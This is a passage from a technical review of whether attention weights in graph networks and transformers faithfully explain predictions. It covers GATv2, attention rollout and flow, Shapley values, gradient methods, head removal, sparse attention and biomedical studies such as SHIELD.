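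The relevant node is the one for which the sine of this difference is larger. In the easy task, all the numbers lie between 0 and π/2, where the sine only rises, so the outer node with the larger number is always the relevant one. In the harder task, the numbers go up to π and the sine rises and then falls, so the answer also depends on the central node's number. If the outer nodes have the numbers 2 and 3, the first is relevant when the central node's number is 0, and the second when it is 1.5.

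In the easy task, GATv2 gave the right node the highest weight in every test case. In the harder task, it did so in 49.7% of cases, about as often as a random choice between the two outer nodes would. A modified network did so in 98.2% of cases.

GATv2 can compute dynamic attention, but Neumeier and colleagues show that it may not learn to do so in training. If the values for all neighbours fall on the same side of zero, LeakyReLU has the same slope for all of them. A change in the central node's contribution then shifts all their scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so training gets no signal about how to use the central node. In a large graph, some neighbours' values will usually fall on different sides of zero, but in a graph with three nodes they may all stay on the same side throughout training.

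The modified network replaces LeakyReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), whose slope changes smoothly. It also processes the central node separately, with a fixed weight of 1, so that it can subtract one number from another. The separate processing alone left the success rate at 49.7%. These figures come from a single set of starting parameters, but the modified network also generally did better over 100 random starts.

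The failure in the harder task is not evidence that attention weights were a wrong measure of which inputs GATv2 used, because the network's predictions were also poor, with a mean error of 0.135 against 0.018 for the modified network. If GATv2 used the wrong neighbour to make its prediction, a high weight on that neighbour was correct.

The easy task is better evidence about the size of the weights. One outer node was fully relevant and the other was irrelevant, so if weights measured relevance, the relevant node's weight would always have been near 1. GATv2 always gave that node the highest weight, but the weight was generally fairly low. The modified networks gave it more than 0.9 in over 80% of cases, but still sometimes gave it a low weight. Neumeier and colleagues conclude that the highest weight can identify the most relevant node, but its size does not measure how relevant the node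 is.

GATv2's weights may have been low because the model can only average its inputs, and training probably adjusted the weights to bring that average closer to the required difference. A weight can thus help compute the output as well as select an input, so a fixed threshold on its size could miss a node that was always ranked first.

### When attention can tell edges apart

These experiments leave open whether a better network could always find the right edges. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) answers this for a simple kind of random graph. Its n nodes belong to two groups of about equal size, and the node features in each group scatter around that group's centre with standard deviation σ. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same group and q if they are not. If p is larger than q, a network identifying a node's group should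 attend to the edges within groups.

Let x be a node's position on the line through the two centres, with 0 halfway between them. Fountoulakis and colleagues construct a scoring function that simplifies to

eᵢⱼ = c(|xᵢ + xⱼ| − |xᵢ − xⱼ|)

where c is a positive constant. For nodes at 3 and 2, the score is 4c. For nodes at 3 and −2, it is −4c. The score is positive whenever both nodes are on the same side.

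The original GAT cannot do this with one head because its attention is static, so a head that favours neighbours on the positive side also favours them for targets on the negative side. Two heads can do it if each handles one group.

Whether the scoring function works depends on how far apart the centres are. If the distance is much larger than σ√(log n), almost no node falls on the wrong side, so attention separates the two kinds of edge perfectly with high probability. Each edge within a group gets a weight of about 2/(np), an equal share among the neighbours in the same group, and edges between groups get weights close to zero.

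In that situation, however, attention reliably finds the right edges, but they aren't needed to identify a node's group. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier that uses only each node's own features, and ignores the graph, also labels every node correctly.

When the centres are closer together, no attention mechanism based on the two nodes' features can classify every edge correctly. If each centre is κσ from the midpoint, any such mechanism misclassifies at least a fraction 2Q(κ)² of the edges between groups, where Q(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds κ. This minimum is 5% for κ = 1 and 19% for κ = 0.5.

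The original GAT does even worse. If the centres are no more than a fixed multiple of σ apart, then for almost every node, at least nine tenths of the neighbours in each group get a weight within a constant factor of an equal share (1/d for d neighbours). The differences between these weights mostly reflect noise in the features, but min-max rescaling would still turn them into a list of influential edges.

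Good weights are also only loosely connected to good predictions. Fountoulakis and colleagues show that even a network with perfect information about the edges misclassifies some nodes if the centres are close enough together. In the easy case, a network can classify every node correctly either by spreading attention over the node's own group or by putting almost all of it on the self-loop.

The theorems establish what attention can do but not whether training will achieve it, and the experiments used parameters set by formula rather than by training. Fountoulakis and colleagues saw the same pattern on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv, but only after using the true labels to move the class centres closer together or further apart. For ordinary data, the practical advice is to supply informative edge features, so that attention does not have to infer the importance of edges from noisy nodes.

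### Added edges and unstable weights

Even a ranking that is right on one graph may change if the graph is altered slightly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, added edges and neighbouring nodes to a small number of nodes in several large graphs. Both the attention weights and the predictions of GAT and GATv2 changed, often drastically.

They propose replacing the original attention weights w with new weights w̃ that meet four conditions for every node:

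1. The k neighbours with the largest weights are mostly the same under w̃ as under w.
2. Small changes to w̃ leave most of its top k neighbours in place.
3. The predictions with w̃ are close to those with w.
4. Small changes to w̃ hardly affect the predictions.

The third condition is necessary because the order of the weights does not determine the output. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) rank three neighbours identically but can give very different averages.

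The number of neighbours two lists share has no usable gradient, so Hu and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. They then train the model to minimise a weighted sum of four terms, one per condition. For the second and fourth terms, they search for the most damaging change to the weights within a fixed limit and train against that change.

The table shows F1 scores for GAT before and after the additions. Adversarial training, one of the comparison methods, is a general defence that trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

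| Graph | GAT | With adversarial training | With the four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon photo products | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Amazon computer products | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Computer science co-authors | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Physics co-authors | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Arxiv citations | 0.68 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.68 |

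The predictions became much more stable, with little or no loss of accuracy on the unaltered graphs. The attention weights also changed less than in the plain GAT. But on the photo products, two general defences kept the attention weights almost as stable, so the advantage there was mainly in the predictions.

Hu and colleagues also removed edges in order of attention. On the unaltered graph of photo products, removing the edges with the largest weights reduced accuracy far more than removing those with the smallest. After the additions, removing low-weight edges from GAT and GATv2 increased accuracy, so edges with little attention must have been affecting the output. With the new weights, the original pattern returned.

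This removal test is better evidence of faithfulness than the four conditions, because none of the four requires the weights to reflect what the prediction depended on. The first condition keeps the original top neighbours, so it also keeps any mistakes in the original ranking. The second forces a gap between the top k weights and the rest, since otherwise a small change could swap them. That gap gives a clean list, but it appears because training rewards it. If added edges change how a network reaches its prediction, a faithful explanation should change too.

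### Training attention to select edges

Another approach makes selecting edges part of the prediction. Miao and colleagues' network, GSAT, keeps each edge with its own probability p during training. It computes these probabilities from the whole graph and predicts the label from the edges that are left. An edge that is necessary for the prediction should get a p close to 1, because randomly dropping it would cause errors.

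Without a further rule, the network could simply keep everything. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = −log P(correct label | sampled graph) + β · KL(edge probabilities ‖ reference probabilities)

The second part penalizes information from the original graph, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference keeps every edge with probability 0.7. The penalty for an edge is then zero at p = 0.7 and β times ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 at p = 1. Raising p to 1 is worthwhile only if the edge improves the prediction by more than that penalty. Edges that don't help stay near 0.7 instead of falling to zero, so the explanation consists of the edges with p close to 1.

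GSAT's penalty limits information without fixing the number of edges or requiring them to be connected. This matters for molecules, where the groups of atoms behind a property vary in size and may lie far apart. In one artificial dataset, the label depended on whether a graph contained two or three separate houses, and GSAT picked out the houses accurately.

Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the selected edges contain no patterns that merely happen to correlate with the label in the training data, a guarantee that ordinary attention lacks. But training uses a limited number of graphs and minimises an upper bound on the ideal objective, so a trained network may still select edges that contain such patterns.

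Methods that search for important edges after training can also give worse explanations the longer they are optimised. On Mutag, a dataset of molecules, PGExplainer and a similar method called GraphMask produced good explanations in their first five to ten rounds of optimisation. After that, their loss kept falling, but their explanations matched the ground truth much less closely. They were apparently selecting irrelevant edges that happened to produce the right output. Without a known answer, a user would not know when to stop optimising.

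Across eight datasets, GSAT improved the match with known edges by up to 20% over the best earlier methods, and prediction accuracy by up to 5%. But a better match does not guarantee a more faithful explanation. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on brain scans to produce more consistent heatmaps. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%, but only one of three faithfulness tests improved, while one got worse and one stayed the same.

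GSAT has an advantage over such heatmaps because it makes its prediction from a graph without the dropped edges. Those edges can still influence the prediction indirectly, since the network uses the whole graph to select which edges to keep. In principle, it could keep an irrelevant edge whenever it detects a certain motif elsewhere, and then predict the label from the presence of that edge.

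## Transformers with many layers and heads

The graph networks in the previous section had two or three layers. LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, has 1,024 attention heads spread over 32 layers. Each layer after the first applies its weights to vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Researchers have tried to follow attention through the layers, to find the heads that matter, and to train models that use fewer links.

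### Why one layer says little about the input

A transformer layer adds each position's previous vector to the output of attention. Attention weights do not cover this step, called the residual connection. A head can put 0.9 of its weight on another word and still barely change the vector at the current position, because the head's output is small compared with the previous vector.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. It can amplify, erase or combine the information that attention brought in, and attention weights don't measure these changes.

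In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Attention differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers. In their examples, it was almost uniform above the third layer, probably because the vectors at all positions carried similar information by then.

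Another problem is that a head with nothing useful to collect often puts its weight on a token with little content, such as the separator in BERT. In models that generate text, that token is often the first one. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Wahba and colleagues note that image models also have them, in irrelevant parts of the picture.

A sink will usually top a list of influential inputs. Deleting it only partly solves the problem. If a head puts 0.97 of its weight on the sink and divides the other 0.03 among fifty words, min-max rescaling of those fifty weights still gives the highest-weighted word a value of 1, even though the head put almost no weight on any of them.

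### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of a vector that comes from a particular position in the layer below. It has three steps:

1. Average the weights of all heads in each layer, giving one matrix W per layer.
2. Account for the residual connection by replacing W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. Half of every vector then comes from its own position.
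3. Multiply the matrices, starting from the first layer: R₁ = A₁, R₂ = A₂R₁, and so on.

Each row of the result gives each input token's share in one vector. In the following example, a network has two layers and two tokens, and it predicts from the vector at position 1 after the second layer.

| Layer and position | Raw weight on positions 1 and 2 | After adding the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
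| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, position 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |

The share of token 1 in the final vector is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

and the share of token 2 is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28. The second layer's raw weights favour position 2, but rollout gives most of the credit to token 1, which reaches the final vector through both positions.

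The even split in step 2 assumes that the attention step always adds a vector as large as the one already there. If the added vector were only a tenth as large, the split would be about 0.09 to 0.91, and token 1's share in the example would rise from 0.72 to 0.93.

Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks and the length and direction of the vectors that the weights multiply, so sinks can dominate its results. Suppose every later token in a text-generating model puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, which can attend only to itself. Each layer then leaves the other tokens with at most 0.55 of their remaining credit. After six layers, rollout assigns more than 97% of the total to the first token, even if the vectors that the heads take from it are close to zero.

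Text-generating models distort rollout even without a sink, because they block attention to later tokens and so give early tokens more routes to the output. With three tokens, two layers, equal attention to every permitted token and no residual connections, the first, second and third tokens have shares of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 in the last vector. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction, and recommend correcting for it before using either of their methods on models that have it.

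### Attention flow

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights in the same matrices A as capacities. A standard maximum-flow algorithm then computes how much could flow between a vector in a high layer and one input token if no link carried more than its weight.

A path can carry only as much as the link with the smallest weight, so its flow is the minimum of the weights along it instead of their product. In the example, the flow for token 1 is min(0.7, 0.9) + min(0.3, 0.3) = 1.0, and the flow for token 2 is min(0.7, 0.1) + min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.4. The two add up to more than 1 because the algorithm runs separately for each token and can use the same capacity both times. In deeper networks the paths share links, so adding up their minimums would count some capacity twice within a single run, which the algorithm has to prevent.

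Flow is much slower than rollout. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimates, doubling the length of a text requires about four times as much computation for rollout and about sixteen times as much for flow. Flow also tends to spread credit over a group of tokens, while rollout picks out fewer. Both methods leave out the same parts of the network, and neither method's scores depend on the class one wants to explain.

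To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the rank correlation between that change and the attention from the token used for the prediction, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
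| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as either method does with all six layers, so they would have been enough to list the important words for this model. Flow has a clearer advantage when measured against gradient importance, scoring 0.61 in the last layer compared with 0.53 for raw weights in the first.

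The results were much weaker for a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews. At the last layer, the correlations with gradient importance were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues later found similarly low agreement between rollout and other importance measures on DistilBERT. Rollout and flow may work better when the answer depends mainly on one word, such as the subject of a verb.

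*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) combines the attention matrices of all heads and layers in a graph transformer into a single graph of how information moves between the input nodes. When every node could attend to every other node, this attention graph tended not to resemble the original graph, so its strongest edges may join nodes that are not connected in the data. El, Choudhury and colleagues also found that, on graphs whose neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes, different types of graph transformer could perform about equally well with distinct patterns of attention. An attention graph can therefore describe one trained network without showing which connections the task requires.

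### Attention flow and Shapley values

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in the group S take part. A player's Shapley value is the amount that player adds to v on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

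Suppose two words carry the same evidence and a model needs only one of them to answer correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, whichever word is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Averaged over the two orders, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5. Leave-one-out gives both words zero, because removing either one alone doesn't change the score.

Shapley values divide a payoff among players and always add up to the full payoff. Players who always add the same amount get equal values, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a faithful explanation should have such properties. They claim to prove that attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in trivial cases, but that attention flows are Shapley values when the players all come from the same layer and the payoff is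 the total flow.

Their proof assumes that blocking one player leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, showed that this is false, because players in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can pass on only 0.5. The total flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm run once on the whole network might instead send 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other.

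Metzger and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but only trivially, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge. Any list of numbers, including raw attention weights, consists of Shapley values if the payoff is defined as their sum. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky exclude raw attention weights by assuming that when a player leaves, the remaining players divide that player's weight among themselves.

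The more serious difficulty is that the payoff, total flow, is calculated from the attention weights alone, so dividing it fairly may not divide credit for the prediction fairly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, though they think it reflects the model's confidence. The SHAP methods discussed earlier use the model's output as the payoff, which is much closer to what people want to explain.

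### Multiplying attention by gradients

Another way to improve on raw weights is to multiply each weight α by its gradient G, which adds information about the output. Serrano and Smith did this in their removal tests. A sink with a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.009, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 2 scores 0.1.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses this idea in a method for deep transformers. The method scores each head in every layer with layer-wise relevance propagation, combines these scores with gradients, removes negative contributions, and aggregates the results across layers. Unlike rollout, it gives a different map for each class.

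A later version by the same researchers uses the attention weights directly. For each layer it computes

Ā = positive part of (sum over heads of α × G)

and then updates a relevance matrix by R ← R + ĀR, starting from the identity matrix. This is close to rollout with gradient-weighted attention. The residual connection still enters at a fixed strength, and discarding negative values removes evidence against the class.

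Wahba and colleagues compared several such methods on six models that describe images. They covered the parts of the image that each method rated highest with a plain colour and measured how much the probability of the word being explained fell. The table shows the average score over the six models on one set of photographs, where higher is better.

| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, summed over heads and layers | 1.61 |
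| Attention × gradient, summed over heads and layers | 1.77 |
| The later method of Chefer and colleagues | 1.52 |
| WISH | 2.21 |

Multiplying attention weights by the gradient improved on raw attention in all six models, as Eggen and colleagues found for text classifiers. The later method of Chefer and colleagues, which also traces these products through the layers, scored below raw attention in five of the six. The two gradient methods also measure the output at different points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tracing through layers.

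Like the norm, the product αG gives a sink almost no importance, even if blocking the sink would change the output. WISH's removal formula accounts for this by subtracting the average gradient from G.

### Removing heads

Averaging attention weights across heads treats all heads as equally important. Researchers have tested whether they are by removing heads one at a time. In their January 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng report that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones whose removal mattered most, and that removing some prominent heads had almost no effect. In one translation model, removing 79% of the heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points.

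The review is a secondary source, and some of its figures need checking. For example, it reports that Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of 0.35 between rollout and the effects of removing heads, but their paper contains no such experiment.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found redundancy among the heads of a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. They scored each head by how strongly its output pushed the prediction towards one class and by how much it contributed to the vectors inside the network. Removing the six heads with the highest scores lowered the classifier's F1 score from about 0.912 to 0.898. None of the sets of six heads they tried removing lowered it by more than 0.015.

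A head may have been active even if removing it reduces performance only slightly, because other heads may carry the same information. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only when another head is removed. Removing a head, like altering attention weights, can also put the network in a state that did not occur in training. These experiments measure how much the model depends on a head, but they do not identify which words the head used.

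### Estimating the effect of blocking attention

WISH, a method by Wahba and colleagues, uses their removal formula to find the heads whose attention to an image matters to a particular word in its description.

An exact test would have to recompute a layer for every head. The formula instead multiplies the change in each weight by its gradient, which assumes the gradient stays the same throughout the change. WISH gets an output partway through the network by applying the model's final word-prediction step to the vector after that layer.

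For each head, WISH blocks only the parts of the image that support the word. Otherwise, a head with strong evidence for the word in one place and against it in another could score close to zero. WISH then ranks the heads by score and cuts the list where the scores stop falling steeply. For the word "sheep" in one caption, this left 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads.

Preventing the selected heads from attending to any part of the image reduced the probability of the words for objects by 19 to 59% on one set of photographs, depending on the model, and by 41 to 83% on another. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads changed this probability by at most about 4%.

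Wahba and colleagues also built heatmaps from 64 heads chosen in different ways. The maps show gradients rather than attention weights, so the comparison tests only the choice of heads. Overlap is the percentage agreement between the map and the outline of the named object.

| How the heads were chosen | Overlap with the object | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| WISH | 36.7 | 2.19 |
| Most attention to the image | 18.8 | 1.45 |
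| Most attention to the named object | 16.7 | 1.31 |
| At random | 17.5 | 1.03 |

Maps from the heads that attended most to the object overlapped with it no better than maps from random heads. Wahba and colleagues conclude that where a head attends is a poor guide to where its evidence lies. The deletion scores support a weaker conclusion, because heads chosen by attention still did better than heads chosen at random. Overlap with the object also partly measures how plausible a map looks to people, rather than which inputs the model used, because a model may recognise a sheep from the field around it.

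WISH's estimate leaves out the effect of later layers. When Wahba and colleagues instead ranked heads by their measured effect on the final prediction, the overlap fell by at least 7.8 points. They suggest that the final prediction may not show where a head gets its evidence. Someone who wants to know what determined the final prediction might still reasonably prefer the ranking by measured effect.

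For a single word, testing every head exactly took only 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimate, because the researchers recomputed just one layer at one position for each test. For batches of 1,024 words, it took about 11 to 13 times as long. The exact test is therefore practical for anyone explaining only a few words.

### Circuit tracing and fixed attention

Circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, produces a graph of how a language model reached its next word. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "opposite" or "large". A separately trained network approximates the model's feed-forward layers as combinations of a small number of these features. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give the strength of an edge between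 two features as

a = f J g

Here f is the vector that the first feature adds to the network's state, g is the vector used to detect the second feature, and J describes how f changes on the way to the second feature. To compute J, circuit tracing holds all the nonlinear steps, including softmax, fixed at the values they had for this text, so the attention weights become constants.

This makes the effects additive, but it doesn't show why the weights have the values they do. Suppose a head copies a feature with strength 3 from "large" to the last position with a weight of 0.8. The graph shows a contribution of 2.4. If the word "opposite" raised that weight from 0.1 to 0.8, the contribution would have been 0.3 without it. The graph has no edge from "opposite" for this effect because it treats the 0.8 as given. Jain and Wallace's gradient importance has the same limitation, since it also holds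 the weights fixed.

Explaining the attention weight itself requires tracing which features influenced the query and the key. Draye and colleagues did this for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", in a version of GPT-2 they had trained to use few attention links. Five links between the position of "large" and the last position carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small". The keys depended mostly on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries on features for bracketed text. In the ordinary GPT-2, more than forty heads carried the same share of the effect, which made the analysis much harder.

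### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye and colleagues' training method gives every attention link a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that it is open depends on the query and the key. The new output of a head for target i is

Σⱼ gᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where g is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, and v is the value vector. Starting from a finished language model, training reduces the expected number of open gates for as long as the model's prediction error stays near a chosen target. If the error rises above the target, the training puts more emphasis on prediction again.

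They applied this to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (7 billion). On average, GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo 0.44%. The targets allowed error to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of standard tests.

Much smaller parts of the network were then enough to explain its behaviour. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of letters. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by how much the answer changed when they replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. They kept the top heads and froze the rest. Nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

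They also applied circuit tracing to ten prompts. The sparse GPT-2 needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to cover 90% of the attribution for an edge between two features. Analysing one graph took several minutes instead of several hours. They did not repeat this on OLMo because training the feature network would have taken too many resources.

If a head's gate between two positions is closed, no information passed between them through that head. Ordinary attention weights don't support such a firm conclusion, because they are never exactly zero and many small weights can add up. Gates should also reduce the need for attention sinks, since when a head has no useful information to collect, it can close all its gates instead of putting its weight somewhere harmless.

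The sizes of the remaining weights are not clearly more faithful than before. The weights still multiply vectors of different lengths that already mix several tokens. They also depend on the closed links, because softmax runs over all links and the gates do not rescale the result. If softmax gives 0.9 to a closed link and 0.1 to an open one, the open link keeps a weight of 0.1 even though it is the only one in use. Draye and colleagues found the important links by intervention and attribution, not by the size of their weights, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

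The sparse model may also solve a task differently from the original. In a small experiment on adding two-digit numbers, Draye and colleagues trained one transformer with a penalty on links and one without. Both added correctly, but the sparse model attended to the digits being added and then to the carried digit, if there was one, while the ordinary model spread information over all positions. The clear pattern explains the sparse model, but it doesn't show that the ordinary model used a messier version of the same procedure.

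## Applied studies and human readers

Biologists and doctors usually read attention weights to learn about tissue, brains or patients rather than about the network. They infer from a large weight that the network relied on an input, and then that the input matters to the disease. The second inference can fail even if the weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of the prediction, because a network can predict an outcome from anything correlated with it.

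### How often researchers test the assumption

In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 papers from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mostly models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. Attention weights were the most common basis for explanations, used in 34.6% of the papers on explanation algorithms. Of the 81 evaluations of explanations they counted, 47 were qualitative, 26 used an objective measure, and only three were systematic studies with people. Some of those 26 tested plausibility, because Kibria and colleagues count a match between a generated explanation and a human-written one as faithfulness.

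*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of fetal ultrasound. Of these, 63 offered some kind of explanation, 14 of them with attention rollout. Only 22 measured faithfulness.

Even careful researchers assume that attention weights show which inputs matter. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, audited a system for recognising autism that had a reported balanced accuracy of 0.999. They found five sources of information leakage in the evaluation, and fixing all five lowered the balanced accuracy to 0.632. Yet they chose a graph attention network partly because its weights are "directly interpretable" as the relative importance of each connection, and did not test whether this was true. Their main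 findings don't depend on this assumption.

### SHIELD and interactions between cells

*SHIELD* (Sehra, Ruf and colleagues, 2026) used attention to look for interactions between cells in diseased tissue. Its main dataset has measurements of 27 proteins in each of about 1.5 million cells from 15 men with liver cancer. The cells come from regions that experts had marked as healthy liver, tumour rim or tumour core. Sehra and colleagues randomly divided the immune cells of each region into 500 groups and made each group into a graph by joining cells up to 200 micrometres apart. They trained a one-layer GAT on ten patients to predict the region a graph came from, and tested it on the other five. Its balanced accuracy was about 80%, compared with 33% for guessing.

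The network never receives the cell types. After training, Sehra and colleagues use them to sort the edges and compute an interaction score for each ordered pair of types:

score(k, l) = sum of αᵢⱼ / number of edges, over all edges where cell i has type k and its neighbour j has type l

Dividing by the number of edges keeps a pair from scoring high merely because it is common. They also drop pairs that make up less than 1% of a cell type's connections. They then rank each cell type's partners with Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, and correct the results for the number of tests.

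Macrophages were among the top partners of MAIT cells, a type of T cell, in healthy liver and at the tumour rim. In a second dataset, from the pancreases of twelve donors, the network distinguished between recent, long-standing and no diabetes. The scores in this dataset linked T cells to the insulin-producing beta cells that the disease destroys.

These tests show that some pairs have unusually large weights, but not that the pairs influenced the classification. They may also overstate how well the pattern would hold in other patients. The diabetes study split only twelve donors into four subsets, and all 1,082 graphs in the test set come from one of these. Neighbouring graphs also share cells. If each graph counts as a separate observation, a tiny p-value may reflect a pattern that is consistent within a few people.

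### Comparison with plain proximity

Sehra and colleagues compared the score for each pair of cell types with how often the two occur near each other. Many of the top-scoring pairs were rare, with average co-occurrence below 8%, and below 2% for beta cells and T cells in recent diabetes. They conclude that SHIELD finds important interactions that a count of neighbours would miss.

The scores clearly measure something other than frequency, but rare pairs can score high even if the network gives all of a cell's neighbours equal attention. Suppose one MAIT cell has two neighbours, both macrophages, and another has ten, all T cells. Each macrophage then gets a weight of 0.5 and each T cell gets 0.1, so macrophages account for 17% of the edges but score five times as high as T cells. Multiplying each weight by the MAIT cell's number of neighbours, as CEFCON does, would give both pairs a score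 of 1.

The same effect could explain an odd result from one of their robustness checks. As they removed more macrophages from the liver data, the interaction scores in healthy tissue rose. They attribute this to a shift in the data, but removing cells also leaves fewer neighbours to share the attention, which raises the remaining weights.

A high score may also say more about one cell type than about the pair. SHIELD averages the updated features of all n cells and applies a linear classifier. Without the nonlinear step in between, the output for a class would be

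F = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ yⱼ

where yⱼ is the solo output of cell j, meaning the output the network would give for that cell alone. A macrophage next to a MAIT cell contributes its own solo output times the weight. If macrophages differ between healthy liver and tumour, the network could give them large weights for that reason, whether or not they interact with MAIT cells. A useful check would be to see whether macrophages score just as highly with every other cell type.

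Sehra and colleagues also shuffled edges at random, and report that SHIELD still classified well and found meaningful interactions. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the result is less reassuring the more edges they shuffled. Shuffling joins cells that were not close together, so if the scores hold up after heavy shuffling, they cannot depend much on which cells were neighbours.

They also left out self-loops, because the network had put most of its attention on them and this hid the other connections. The high attention on self-loops suggests that a cell's own proteins were more useful for the task than those of its neighbours. Without self-loops, all of a cell's attention has to go to its neighbours, even if none of them is informative.

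### Agreement with known biology

The main support for SHIELD's scores is that they match earlier findings. Ruf and colleagues had already linked MAIT cells and macrophages in liver cancer, and supported the link with experiments in mice. However, they had found the link in the same liver images, and Ruf also co-wrote the SHIELD paper. The agreement therefore shows that SHIELD can recover a known pattern from these data, but does not replicate the finding in new patients.

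It is also weak evidence about the network. The classifier might have relied on macrophages alone and still produced a high score for the pair. As with the sentiment phrases in Kilic and Tulu's hotel reviews, the match with known biology shows only that the list is plausible.

The comparison with the literature was a weak test of SHIELD. Sehra and colleagues treat the macrophage result as confirmation, and a strong link between MAIT cells and granulocytes, which earlier work had not reported, as a discovery. In the pancreas, they interpret high scores for pairs of beta cells and T cells as immune surveillance in healthy donors and as an immune attack in recent diabetes. These pairs have no scores in long-standing diabetes, which they say matches the expected course of the disease. But almost no beta cells are left by then, so any set of weights would have given the same result.

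A stricter test would be to list known interactions and pairs that are unlikely to interact before looking at the scores, then check whether the trained network separates the two lists better than an untrained one. Another would be to remove the highest-scoring edges and see whether this worsens classification more than removing other edges does.

Sehra and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "do not imply functional or causal relationships" and should serve as hypotheses for experiments. This is the right way to use them, but elsewhere the paper describes the interactions as ones that "drive β cell depletion".

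### Removing edges before naming biomarkers

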